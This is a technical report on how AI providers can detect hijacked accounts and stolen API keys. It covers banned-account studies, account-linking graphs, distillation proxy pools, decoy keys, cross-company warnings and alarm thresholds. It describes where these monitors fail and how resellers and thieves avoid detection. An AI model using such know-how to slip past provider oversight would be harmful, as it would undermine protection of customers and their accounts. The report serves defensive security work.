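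All of these tests concern harm, and none measures how well a monitor notices work that differs from a particular customer's own. The comparison half of the table therefore still has no published error rates from an AI service.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Evidence of real misuse comes mainly from accounts that a provider has already caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage.

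The most common activity was developing malware, in 560 accounts. The strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues weight such activities heavily in the scoring, which may explain part of this gap.

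The number of techniques was only weakly related to risk (a correlation of 0.27). The group behind a large espionage campaign, which got the maximum score of 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of the attack without human help. Whether people used a chat window, an API key or a coding agent also made little difference to risk.

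Lateral movement is therefore a strong but rare sign of misuse. An alarm based on it alone would have missed 93.5% of these accounts and gone off only after the thief had broken into a network.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Readers can't tell from these accounts how good Anthropic's detection is, because recall also depends on the hijackings the company missed, and a list of banned accounts contains only the ones it caught. Suppose the 832 were all the accounts Anthropic caught. Its recall would be 83% if it missed 168 others and 8% if it missed 9,168, but the list would be the same either way.

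The real sample is even more selective, because the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as its sources of leads. Methods that these sources can already detect will be overrepresented. The study also doesn't report how many of the 832 accounts were hijacked, and people using stolen accounts may behave differently from people who open their own.

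The sample also doesn't show how useful an alarm for lateral movement would be, because it contains no innocent accounts. If 0.01% of innocent customers carry out lateral movement, it is 650 times as common among the banned accounts. If 1% do, perhaps because they test networks for a living, it is only 6.5 times as common. Anthropic could measure the actual rate among its own customers.

### Weigh content and usage records together

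These are likelihood ratios, like the ones for networks and client software in the previous section, so a provider can multiply them together to combine evidence from content and usage records. For an example with invented numbers, suppose that thieves have hijacked 1,000 of a provider's million accounts.

| What happens on the account this week | Hijacked accounts | Innocent accounts | Likelihood ratio |
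|---|---|---|---|
| Calls from a new network | 600 (60%) | 19,980 (2%) | 30 |
| First scan of an outside network | 100 (10%) | 999 (0.1%) | 100 |
| Both, if the two were independent | 60 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Both, in an actual count | 80 | 400 | 200 |

The odds that an account has been hijacked start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 30 and then by 100 raises them to about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. But in the actual count, 80 of 480 accounts were hijacked, or 17%.

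The product is too high because the two signals tend to occur together in innocent accounts. A company that starts testing its security may hire an outside tester, who runs scans from a new network. The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for the new network by the ratio for scanning *among accounts that already have a new network*. About 13% of the hijacked accounts in that group and 2% of the innocent ones run a scan, a ratio of 6.7 instead of 100, and 30 × 6.7 is about 200.

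This problem is worse when two monitors read the same prompt. If each has a ratio of 20 and they always agree, the second adds nothing, but multiplying the ratios would give 400. A provider can avoid this by counting such signals as a group. It could also train a model to give overlapping signals less weight, if it has enough confirmed hijackings for the model to learn from.

Content can also help clear a customer. Suppose that after a move to a new network, 90% of innocent accounts keep the same system prompt, tools and kind of work, but only 5% of hijacked ones do. If all three are unchanged, the odds of a hijacking are multiplied by 5/90, which reduces the ratio of 30 from the network change to about 1.7. The provider can then leave alone a customer who has only changed cloud companies.

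Guru and colleagues add the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware but no known victim doesn't score zero. Their score ranks cases by how concerning they are, and isn't a probability of theft. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied without a missing piece of evidence making the result zero, because its ratio is 1.

Early evidence from social networks suggests that a model should learn how signals go together. In *Composite Behavioral Modeling for Identity Theft Detection in Online Social Networks*, Wang and Yang (2018) used records from about 31,000 Foursquare users and 81,000 Yelp users. Each record contained a place someone had visited and a comment they had posted about it. To simulate theft, the researchers swapped 5% of the test records between users.

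They compared a model of places, a model of the comments' topics, a "fused" model that raised an alarm if either did, and a joint model that learned which places and topics went together. The joint model did best on both sites. It caught 65.3% of the simulated thefts on Foursquare and 72.2% on Yelp from a single record, at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it caught about 31% on each. With five records and the 1% rate, it caught 93.8% on Foursquare and 97.0% on Yelp.

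Swapped records only simulate theft, and in the Telenor study of logins, real takeovers were much harder to catch than simulated ones. So the comparison between models is more useful than the recall figures. It suggests that a provider can learn something from unusual combinations of familiar things. For example, if a company answers customers from one server and tests its own security from another, a security test from the customer-service server would be strange, even though the company uses that server and runs such tests every day.

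### Should trusted customers get gentler checks?

A provider might reasonably want to relax its content checks for customers with long, clean records. Security researchers have honest reasons for doing work that looks harmful, so they get many of the false alarms, and some will move to a service that bothers them less. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already makes such an exception, although it relies on vetting rather than account age.

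A long record is good evidence about an account's owner, but it doesn't show who has the key today. If long-standing customers were hijacked half as often as others, the provider could justify requiring twice as much evidence before raising an alarm, but not ten times as much. They may even be hijacked more often, since they have had more time to accumulate old keys and former employees. Lenient treatment also makes their credentials more valuable to steal. Isak and Dressman add that a trusted user with innocent stated aims can build up a malicious capability over time.

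A customer's history can justify a more lenient check for harm when the work is of a kind the customer is known to do. It doesn't justify relaxing the check for whether work is unusual for that customer, and a long history makes that check more accurate. The provider could also limit the leniency to requests that come from the customer's usual network and client software. Suppose verified security firms set off 1,000 false alarms a week and do 95% of their testing from their usual servers. The exception would remove about 950 of those alarms, and a thief using a stolen key from elsewhere would still be subject to the full check.

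Malware that controls the customer's own tools would qualify for the exception, because everything about the connection is genuine. Searches for passwords and keys should therefore get the full check on every account, even though security firms will sometimes have to explain legitimate searches.

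## Look for links between accounts and for leaked credentials

A thief with enough keys can keep the change in each account too small to detect by comparing the account's current use with its past use. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts over ten days. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

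Such accounts stand out only when the provider looks at them together. A thief usually has far fewer servers, programs and prompts than keys, so the same ones appear in the accounts of unrelated customers. The accounts may share an exit network (the last network a request crosses before it reaches the provider), a client program, a system prompt or the file names of a coding project. They may also become busy at the same times. In one case Anthropic describes, a dating-app scam used many throwaway organizations but sent its requests through a proxy that investigators could identify by its address.

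### From shared details to a group of accounts

The provider can treat its accounts as a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, and draw a line between two accounts that share a detail. Most shared details mean very little, because thousands of customers use the same large cloud companies and popular tools. The provider should therefore give rare details more weight, for example:

weight = log₁₀(N / n)

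N is the number of accounts, and n is the number of accounts that have the detail this week. The strength of a link between two accounts is the sum of the weights of everything they share. The table shows four customers of an invented provider with a million accounts.

| Detail | Accounts with it | Weight | Bakery | Law firm | Travel agency | Game studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud network | 100,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
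| Popular client program | 100,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A particular exit address | 10 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A particular system prompt | 100 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The bakery and the travel agency have a link of 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, the bakery and the law firm have a link of 7, and the law firm and the travel agency have a link of 6. The game studio's links to the others are only 1 or 2. If the provider keeps only links of 5 or more, the bakery, the travel agency and the law firm form a group, and the game studio is left out even though it uses the same cloud.

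These sums overcount a little. If the exit address belongs to the large cloud, anyone who shares the address also shares the cloud, so the provider should count only the address.

Ignoring common details also makes the calculation practical. Ten accounts that share an address form 45 pairs, while 100,000 accounts that use the same cloud provider form about 5 billion.

The next step is to find dense groups, in which most members have links to most of the others. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a million would still create about 500,000 false links. Chance alone is much less likely to link every account in a group of ten to all the others.

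### Honest reasons to be alike

A group of closely linked accounts may still be legitimate. One contractor might run the bakery's and the travel agency's agents from its own server, with its own standard prompt. Some coding tools and routing services let customers use their own API keys and send all customers' requests from the service's servers. In the provider's logs, this traffic looks almost exactly like traffic from a reseller's pool of stolen keys.

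The provider can keep a list of known services of this kind and find out who runs an unfamiliar server. It can also check when the accounts started to look alike. If 2% of innocent accounts move to a new network in any week, the provider would expect about 0.2 moves among ten unrelated accounts. If eight out of ten accounts moved to the same address in one week, they almost certainly had a common reason, but that reason could be a new tool they all signed up for.

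A customer's old traffic can help show whether the customer has moved to the shared address or a thief has copied its key. After a move, requests from the old servers usually fade away. If a thief has copied the key, the owner's program keeps running on those servers while a second stream of different work starts from the shared address. But a company trying out a new tool may also keep its old program running, so the provider may have to ask the customer.

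### A change that many users make at once

*COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) tested this combination of individual change and group similarity on Twitter and Facebook. The system profiled each user by features such as their posting hours, app, language and the websites they linked to. It also grouped messages that shared four consecutive words or a similar link, and on Twitter it did this hour by hour.

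A group of n similar messages became suspicious when the share that departed from their senders' own profiles exceeded this threshold:

threshold = max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n)

Small groups of messages can easily arise by coincidence, so they need stronger evidence. In a group of 10, more than 77% of the messages had to be out of character, compared with only 32% in a group of 100.

The researchers ran the system on 1.4 billion tweets from May to August 2011. It flagged 343,229 accounts based on similar text, and they could not confirm 12,382 (3.6%) as hijacked. That gives a precision of about 96%, but the study doesn't report a false positive rate across all innocent accounts.

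A separate test shows how much the grouping helped. For 4% of 64,368 randomly chosen users, the latest message did not match the user's profile. The researchers set aside messages from well-known apps, read the other 2,191 and found no hijacking. An alarm for every unusual message would therefore have falsely flagged about one honest user in 25.

Because the method relies on groups of similar messages, it misses attacks on a single account. In July 2011 someone took over a Fox News account and posted a false report that President Obama had been assassinated. The messages differed from the account's profile in everything except language, but there were too few similar ones to form a group. A follow-up paper, *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), extended the approach to individual high-profile accounts. The extended version might also suit an API key that does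 one regular job, but probably not a shared company key.

COMPA also had to account for apps such as Foursquare, which posted messages from a template, so many new users suddenly sent nearly identical text. It exempted apps that many people had used for a long time. An AI provider would likewise need to exempt the standard system prompts of popular coding agents. Similar text is also weaker evidence of a link between accounts at an AI service than it was on Twitter, because a scammer posts the same advertisement from many accounts, while people who buy access from a reseller all ask for different things.

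### Links through addresses and devices

A provider can look for groups of linked accounts without reading any content, which matters for customers with zero data retention. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) linked accounts at a large webmail service by the number of internet addresses they shared during one day. It considered only accounts used from more than a set number of addresses, then applied a standard method for finding tightly connected groups.

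| Minimum number of addresses | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts caught | Flagged accounts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 58% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0.7% | 0% |

When the researchers instead judged accounts one at a time, flagging any with ten or more addresses, 32% of the flags were wrong. Grouping clearly helped, but the 1.7% error rate may be too low. The researchers counted a group as malicious if as few as 10% of its members were known spammers, so innocent accounts in such a group didn't count as errors.

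The minimum of ten would also miss a simple reseller that sends everything through one server, because its accounts would have only one address in common. That minimum suits a botnet, whose computers take turns using the same accounts. For an AI service, weighting details by rarity is probably better than counting them, because one rare address can then be enough to link accounts.

An AI provider would need to separate hijacked accounts from fake ones, which EvilCohort didn't do. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) distinguishes between strong and weak links, which could help. Liu's system, used at a payment platform with 25 million accounts, treats a shared phone number, bank card or identity document as a strong link and a shared device or internet address as a weak one. It merges accounts joined by strong links into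 7.7 million units, then looks for clusters of units joined by weak links. This found about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as using strong links alone. Liu reports "high precision" without giving a figure, and the platform has people review each cluster before it acts.

Victims of theft normally have their own phone numbers and cards, so strong links between their accounts should be rare. If accounts in a group share a server but each has a separate payment history going back years, the provider should suspect stolen keys. Criminals who buy a separate false identity for every account also leave no strong links, but those accounts rarely have years of ordinary use.

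The most direct evidence on account takeover comes from the American bank Capital One. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025) linked each online session to earlier ones that shared its account, device or internet address. The bank's existing model, which scored each session separately, ranked a fraudulent session above an honest one 79.8% of the time. Adding the links raised this to 82.3%, and including which linked sessions had already turned out to be fraudulent raised it to 84.5%.

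That is a moderate gain, and nearly half of it came from confirmed cases. The paper also reports that customers faced less than half as many extra checks, but doesn't give the recall or false positive rate behind that claim. Even so, once an AI provider confirms that a thief used one key, it should immediately recheck every other key that the same server has used.

### What happened when Anthropic banned a pool

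The largest published examples of account linking at an AI company come from distillation campaigns, in which a developer secretly collects Claude's answers to train its own model. These campaigns mostly used fraudulently opened accounts, so they illustrate how a provider can find a network of accounts but are very weak evidence of how many customers' accounts have been hijacked.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize as one operation because it used several kinds of account and several routes to the model, but details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

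A proxy network can also hide a distillation campaign by mixing its requests with those of unrelated customers. One network that did this managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped treating each proxy account as a separate case. It looks for irregular activity in metadata, tries to trace the accounts to a particular organization, and then acts against everything it has connected to that organization. Past bans help it make these connections. For example, more than a dozen unrelated customers were using Claude through one reseller's account, and Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

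Anthropic's campaign against operators it links to the lab behind Alibaba's Qwen models shows how hard detection is. The operators made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which is a normal daily volume for a company's agent.

The operators had two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, and the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies appear to have been using the same proxy services. Anthropic doesn't report how long the second pool lasted or whether it knew about that pool before banning the first.

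The first pool relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that make traffic appear to come from homes, all typical of fake sign-ups. Anthropic writes that proxy services also often use stolen keys, but it does not report what share of the access came from stolen keys in Alibaba's pools or in any other campaign.

How long a provider should investigate before acting depends on whether the operator is using fake accounts or stolen keys. It may be worth waiting to ban fake accounts until the whole network is visible, because banning one pool early prompts the operator to switch to the next. But when keys are stolen, an innocent customer pays for every extra day. A provider that finds both in one group should protect the real customers at once, even if this warns the operator.

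### Search for leaked keys

The provider can sometimes learn that a key has been exposed before a thief uses it. Code-sharing sites such as GitHub search public code for strings in the formats that participating companies use for their keys, and report matches to the company that issued them. The company can then check its own records to see whose key it is and whether it still works.

Speed matters more than completeness when searching for leaked credentials. Unit 42 reports that thieves began reselling access through exposed credentials within minutes, and that the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. A nightly search would be too late for those customers. Even an instant search would miss a key stolen from a company's private systems, which it can't reach.

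A provider should take other signs of hijacking more seriously when an account's key has leaked, even though the leak doesn't prove that anyone has misused the key. Suppose thieves have hijacked 1 in 1,000 ordinary accounts, but 1 in 10 accounts with a publicly exposed key. A call from a new network, with the likelihood ratio of 30 used earlier, raises the probability that the account is hijacked to about 3% for an ordinary account and 77% for an exposed one.

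Batches of infostealer data can provide similar warnings. The provider can compare the session tokens and keys in a batch with its own records to find the affected customers. It should then assume that the thief also has the other passwords saved on the infected computer. These warnings often arrive late, because a seller may give a batch away only after using or selling the best of it. Not finding a customer in public batches is therefore weak evidence that the customer is safe.

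### Plant decoy keys and listen to victims

A decoy key looks like a real one, but no legitimate program uses it. A provider or customer can leave one in public code, a software container or a company's password store, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The French-speaking activist's scanner tested every key it found in public containers, so it might have set off such an alarm on the first day.

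A call on a decoy key shows that someone found the key and tried it, but that person isn't always a criminal. Researchers and security companies also test exposed keys to find out whether they need to warn the owner. False alarms should still be rare.

Decoy keys may be most useful for revealing links between accounts. Suppose someone tries a decoy from a rented server, and within an hour the same server makes calls with twelve customers' keys. The provider then has good reason to investigate all twelve accounts, even if each one's own score is low. To learn more than the thief's address, the provider would have to answer a few requests made with the decoy, since a thief will discard a key that fails the first test. The expense and risk are small if the provider caps the number of answers and applies its usual safety filters.

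Thieves can adapt by testing keys from one server and using them from another, or by avoiding keys that look too easy to find. Decoy keys catch thieves who search widely, but probably do little against someone who targets a single company.

A victim's report can serve the same purpose as a decoy. When a customer disputes a bill, the provider can trace the disputed calls to a server, client or prompt and look for the same one under other keys. One customer with a $50,000 bill might lead the provider to forty others who haven't noticed anything. The provider also needs a way for victims who aren't its customers to report an attack.

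### Exchange warnings between companies

A stolen credential often concerns several companies. If malware infects an employee's laptop, the employer's login system may detect the problem hours before the AI provider does. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, created the Shared Signals Framework for such cases. One company can use it to send another a signed message that, for example, a session should end, a password has changed or an account has been compromised, and the receiving company decides how to respond.

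This works well for business customers whose staff sign in to the AI service through their employer's login system. It helps less with an API key that a developer created years ago, because the login system may have no record of the key. The framework specifies only the format of the messages, so a receiver still has to learn which senders are usually right.

Other warnings concern the attacker's equipment. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities, and it based some of its conclusions about who ran a campaign in part on what partners had seen on their own services. Leading AI developers also share threat information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Banks have a much older equivalent, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC).

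Unit 42 shared its findings on stolen AI keys with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. Receivers should weigh each item on Unit 42's published list separately. The list includes 12 internet addresses that made malicious calls, and three of them are close neighbours on one network, which is a useful clue. It also includes the user agent "Go-http-client/2.0", the default for programs written in Go, so a provider that blocked it would cut off many honest customers. The addresses become less useful once the thief rents another server and someone else takes over the old one.

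No AI company has published how many more hijackings it found by exchanging information, so the only measurements come from banking. In the study of fraud rings described earlier, sharing confirmed cases increased detections of later fraudulent payments by almost half.

A larger test, Project Hertha, gave a smaller gain. The Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, which reported it in 2025, simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions. They gave banks extra warnings from a system that monitored payments between all the banks. The banks found 12% more accounts involved in financial crime than they did alone. For patterns of crime that were new to them, the improvement was 26%.

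The 12% is relative, so a bank that had found 50 of 100 criminal accounts would find 56. Hertha also used artificial data and looked for accounts that criminals use to move money, which is a different problem from account takeover. Still, the benefit is probably greatest with new methods of attack, because one company may see the first few cases and another the next few.

AI providers could start by sharing the easiest information, such as a reseller's server addresses and software fingerprints. These reveal little about any customer, whereas privacy law and contracts limit what providers can exchange about named accounts. It would also help to share which warnings turned out to be wrong, because a mistaken report copied by five companies can otherwise look like five independent confirmations.

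### Forecast which accounts are at risk

A provider can also try to predict which accounts will show suspicious activity in the next month. Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers*, did this with data from late 2016 at an online service with hundreds of millions of users. They gave a model one week of simple login statistics, such as the number of places and networks a person had logged in from, and had it predict which accounts the service would flag as suspicious within 30 days.

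In one test, the model identified 50.6% of the accounts that the service later flagged and wrongly picked 0.49% of the others. Of the accounts it picked, 18.3% were later flagged. From these rates, we can infer that the service flagged only about 0.2% of accounts in the period, so an account the model picked was more than 80 times as likely to be flagged as an average one. With a stricter setting, 35% of the accounts it picked were later flagged, but it identified only 16% of all flagged accounts.

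The researchers wanted to find people likely to fall for phishing. They excluded accounts that already seemed to be under an attacker's control, but they couldn't exclude all of them. The service's labels also mixed fake and hijacked accounts. Some of the apparent forecasts may therefore have been early detections of accounts that were already hijacked, or of fake accounts that hadn't yet become active.

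An AI provider could use either result to decide which customers to help first, for instance by asking them to replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens. Neither result would justify suspending anyone, because more than four in five of the chosen accounts drew no suspicion during the month. The provider would also need to train a new model for API customers, whose risk may depend more on how many old keys they have and who can read them than on how often they travel.

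## Set the alarm threshold and measure what is missed

A provider can combine baselines, content checks and links between accounts into one risk score, but it must still choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more thieves but also bothers more customers whose accounts were not hijacked. Because hijackings are rare, even a detector with a high accuracy rate can produce mostly false alarms.

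### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 organizations, and thieves hijack 200 of them in one week. Its detector performs far better than the login scores tested at LinkedIn and Telenor, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 160 of the hijacked organizations and about 1,000 honest ones, so precision is about 14%, and roughly six in seven alarms are false.

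Axelsson (2000) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by two break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that never missed a break-in could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 records. Recall affected precision much less. At the same false alarm rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowered precision only from 66% to 58%.

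The invented provider is in the same position. Perfect recall would raise its precision from 14% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 24%. Engineers who want fewer wasted investigations will usually do better to start by reducing false alarms from honest customers.

The 0.1% in the example is the share of honest organizations flagged in a week. If a monitor instead judged each request separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. Axelsson notes that the office example fits stolen identities less well, because someone using another person's account probably leaves traces in many more records than a quick break-in does. Those extra traces help a provider that combines the evidence on an account before deciding whether to flag it.

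Tests of AI monitors often assume that misuse is much more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a malicious query rate of 8%, and in its worked example only 44% of flags are correct. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70% at that rate. A monitor that barely met this standard would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. At the invented provider, where hijackings are 400 times rarer, its precision would be about 0.5%.

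How many false alarms investigators will tolerate is uncertain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but thought studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. But Drew and colleagues report that CrowdStrike's investigators worked with a precision of 13.3%, and that the company is extending the system. The investigators reviewed only about 35 of the model's alerts a month, though, so the total workload may matter as much as the share of alerts that are false.

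### Add a second check

Suppose the provider puts each alarm through a second check, which passes 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. This leaves 144 of the 160 true alarms and 50 of the 1,000 false ones. Precision rises to about 74%, and recall falls from 80% to 72%.

The provider doesn't know how many hijackings there are, so it should check what happens if its guess is ten times too high or too low.

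| Organizations hijacked in the week | First check: true and false alarms | Precision | Second check: true and false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 and 1,000 | 1.6% | 14 and 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 160 and 1,000 | 14% | 144 and 50 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 and 1,000 | 62% | 1,440 and 50 | 97% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A provider may report a precision of 97% only because it is measuring during a wave of account thefts, and precision may later fall because the wave has ended.

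The second check can be slow and use many resources because it covers only 1,160 organizations instead of a million. The two checks need to rely on different evidence. For example, the first might use only network and volume records, and the second might compare the work with the customer's past work. If both checks flagged customers for using a new network, the second might confirm half of the first's false alarms, and precision would be only 22%.

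The second check also can't catch a hijacking that the first one missed. To raise recall, the provider has to loosen the first check, which gives the second more work. Suppose a looser first check catches 90% of hijackings and flags 1% of honest organizations. The second check then examines about 10,200 organizations a week and passes on 162 true alarms and 500 false ones, for a recall of 81% and a precision of 24%. Whether nine more percentage points of recall are worth 450 more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed hijacking and a false alarm each do.

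### Derive the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a thief has the account, C the cost of acting against an honest customer, and L the loss that acting would prevent if there is a thief. Acting gains p × L on average and costs (1 − p) × C. The provider should therefore act when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

This is a form of the rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which points out that a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably honest. In Elkan's example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. If the bank bears the whole loss from fraud, it should refuse a $1,000 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, and a $10 payment when it exceeds about 40%.

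Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An AI provider can measure every cost against leaving the account alone. L then includes only future losses, since nothing the provider does now will recover money already spent. The provider should also subtract the disruption to the owner, whose programs stop during a suspension even when the account really was hijacked.

The figures below are invented. The small limit caps a key at its usual hourly volume, while a full suspension stops everything the organization runs.

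| Action | Cost if wrong | Further loss prevented if right | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit one key, suspected resale | $250 | $25,000 | 1% |
| Suspend the organization, suspected resale | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |
| Suspend it when the limit is already in place | $19,750 more | $5,000 more | 80% |
| Suspend it, suspected break-in at another company | $20,000 | $500,000 | 4% |

In the invented example, an average alarm from the first check has a 14% chance of being real, which easily justifies the small limit but not a suspension for resale. After the second check the chance is 74%, which seems enough to suspend unless the limit has already stopped most of the loss. In that case, suspension adds little protection, so the provider needs to be about 80% sure.

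A volume limit does little against a break-in, which may need only a few hundred requests. The threshold for suspension is much lower for a break-in because the loss to outsiders is so large. The $500,000 figure for that loss is a guess, but if the true figure were between $100,000 and $1 million, the threshold would be between 17% and 2%, still well below the one for resale. A provider that counted only the thief's $40 token bill would not suspend the account until it was 99.8% sure.

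All of this requires a real probability, and a risk score often isn't one. Developers commonly train a detector on equal numbers of hijacked and honest accounts because real hijackings are scarce, which builds in starting odds of 1 to 1. At the invented provider, the starting odds are 1 to 4,999. If the detector gives an account a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, the corrected odds are 9 to 4,999, a probability of about 0.18%. Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate differs, so it fails if the thieves in the training data behave differently from those on the service.

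Scores that treat related signals as independent also tend to be too extreme, although they often rank cases in the right order. To check this, the provider can group past alarms by score and see what share of each group investigators confirmed. If only 30% of the alarms scored around 80% were real, the provider should treat the next such alarm as having a 30% chance of being real.

CrowdStrike set its threshold by workload instead. That is practical when staff are limited, but it doesn't show whether a provider has enough staff. If the cost rule justifies 1,000 investigations a week and the team can do 400, the provider can estimate the losses from skipping the other 600 and compare them with the cost of hiring more staff.

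### Measure delay separately

A detector's recall is the same whether it stops a thief after ten minutes or ten days, but the delay can be very expensive. Muncaster quotes a figure of $100,000 a day, which is more than $4,000 an hour. The bill of nearly $1 million that Google and Mandiant reported would mean a loss of about $125,000 an hour if it had built up in less than eight hours, but that rate is probably too high because the bill seems to have grown over several days.

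Traffic from hijacked accounts can be uneven. In 2024 the security company Sysdig watched thieves use other people's access to Amazon's Bedrock service. According to its report *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, they usually made a few hundred requests a day, but 61,000 of the more than 85,000 requests came in a single three-hour window. An alarm that ran once a night would not have gone off until the burst was over.

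Average delay is a poor measure because it normally leaves out the hijackings that the detector never catches. Suppose one detector catches six of ten hijackings, all within an hour. Another catches the same six within an hour and three more after four days. The second has a much longer average delay, yet it is clearly better. A more useful measure is recall by a deadline, such as the share of hijackings caught within an hour, a day and a week. The first detector would score 60% at all three deadlines, and the second would score 60%, 60% and 90%.

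How quickly an alarm must fire depends on the attack. Resale adds to the bill with every call, while a quiet break-in may do most of its harm in one step, when the thief copies a database. The provider needs a fast alarm for volume and a slower one for content, because a single alarm can't handle both well. A reseller would keep running up charges while the provider gathered enough content to be confident, but an alarm that fired within minutes on every odd piece of work would flag too many honest customers.

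The fast alarm can count calls and spending every five minutes without reading any content. That makes 2,016 checks a week, and each could raise a false alarm. If the checks were independent, flagging no more than 0.1% of honest organizations in a week would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2 million per check. Because one busy five-minute period often follows another, the checks aren't independent, so the provider should set the threshold by replaying several weeks of real traffic.

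Even a very high threshold can catch high-volume resale on a small customer's key. The burst of about 1,040 calls a minute in Google's case would be 52 times the normal rate for a customer that usually makes 20 calls a minute, but it would be much less noticeable at a company that already makes 5,000. If the provider responds only by temporarily limiting one key, it can tolerate a fair number of false alarms.

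The slow alarm combines weaker evidence over time. Suppose each day's work on a stolen key is three times as likely to be seen if a thief is using the key as if the owner is, and each day adds new evidence. Starting from the invented provider's odds of 1 to 4,999, the probability of theft passes 4% on the fifth day and 40% on the eighth. The lower threshold for suspected break-ins would therefore trigger the alarm three days sooner.

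Five days is still too long for some attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems and used AI agents there to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The slow alarm should therefore run throughout the day and go off at once if it finds very strong evidence, such as an agent logging in to strangers' systems with stolen passwords. It should wait for more evidence only when the activity is ambiguous.

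### Estimate recall from few cases

Precision is fairly easy to measure because investigators can examine the alarms. Recall depends on hijackings that raised no alarm, which the provider can't count directly. It can estimate their number in at least five ways, each with its own bias.

**Staged hijackings.** The provider's staff can stage hijackings of test accounts, as CrowdStrike's security team did on internal ones. This is the only method that can supply enough cases of every kind, from obvious resale to malware that uses the customer's own tools. It usually overstates recall, because staff tend to stage attacks they already know about. Axelsson describes an early evaluation by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks the systems had not met before. A test account may also have a simpler history than a real customer's, which makes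 the thief easier to detect.

Small tests also leave a lot of doubt about recall. If a detector catches all 20 staged hijackings, its true recall on similar attacks could still be as low as 86%.

A decoy key attracts real thieves, so the test isn't limited to attacks that staff can imagine. The provider has to check whether its ordinary detector would have flagged the thieves' calls without knowing that the key was a decoy. An unused key has no baseline to compare those calls with, so the provider could run an invented customer's program on it for several weeks before leaking it.

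Decoys mostly attract thieves who collect keys in bulk. If those thieves are also the easiest to detect, recall measured with decoys probably overstates overall recall. When a thief sends one test request and leaves without triggering an alarm, it's unclear whether the detector missed a hijacking or there was very little to detect.

**Replay of past incidents.** The provider can run a new detector over old records and count how many known hijackings it would have caught, as CrowdStrike did with 28 cases. Those came from several sources, which is better than relying on one, but every real case on such a list is one that somebody noticed. If the old system found most of them, a new detector that works the same way will score high, and one that finds different thieves may score unfairly low.

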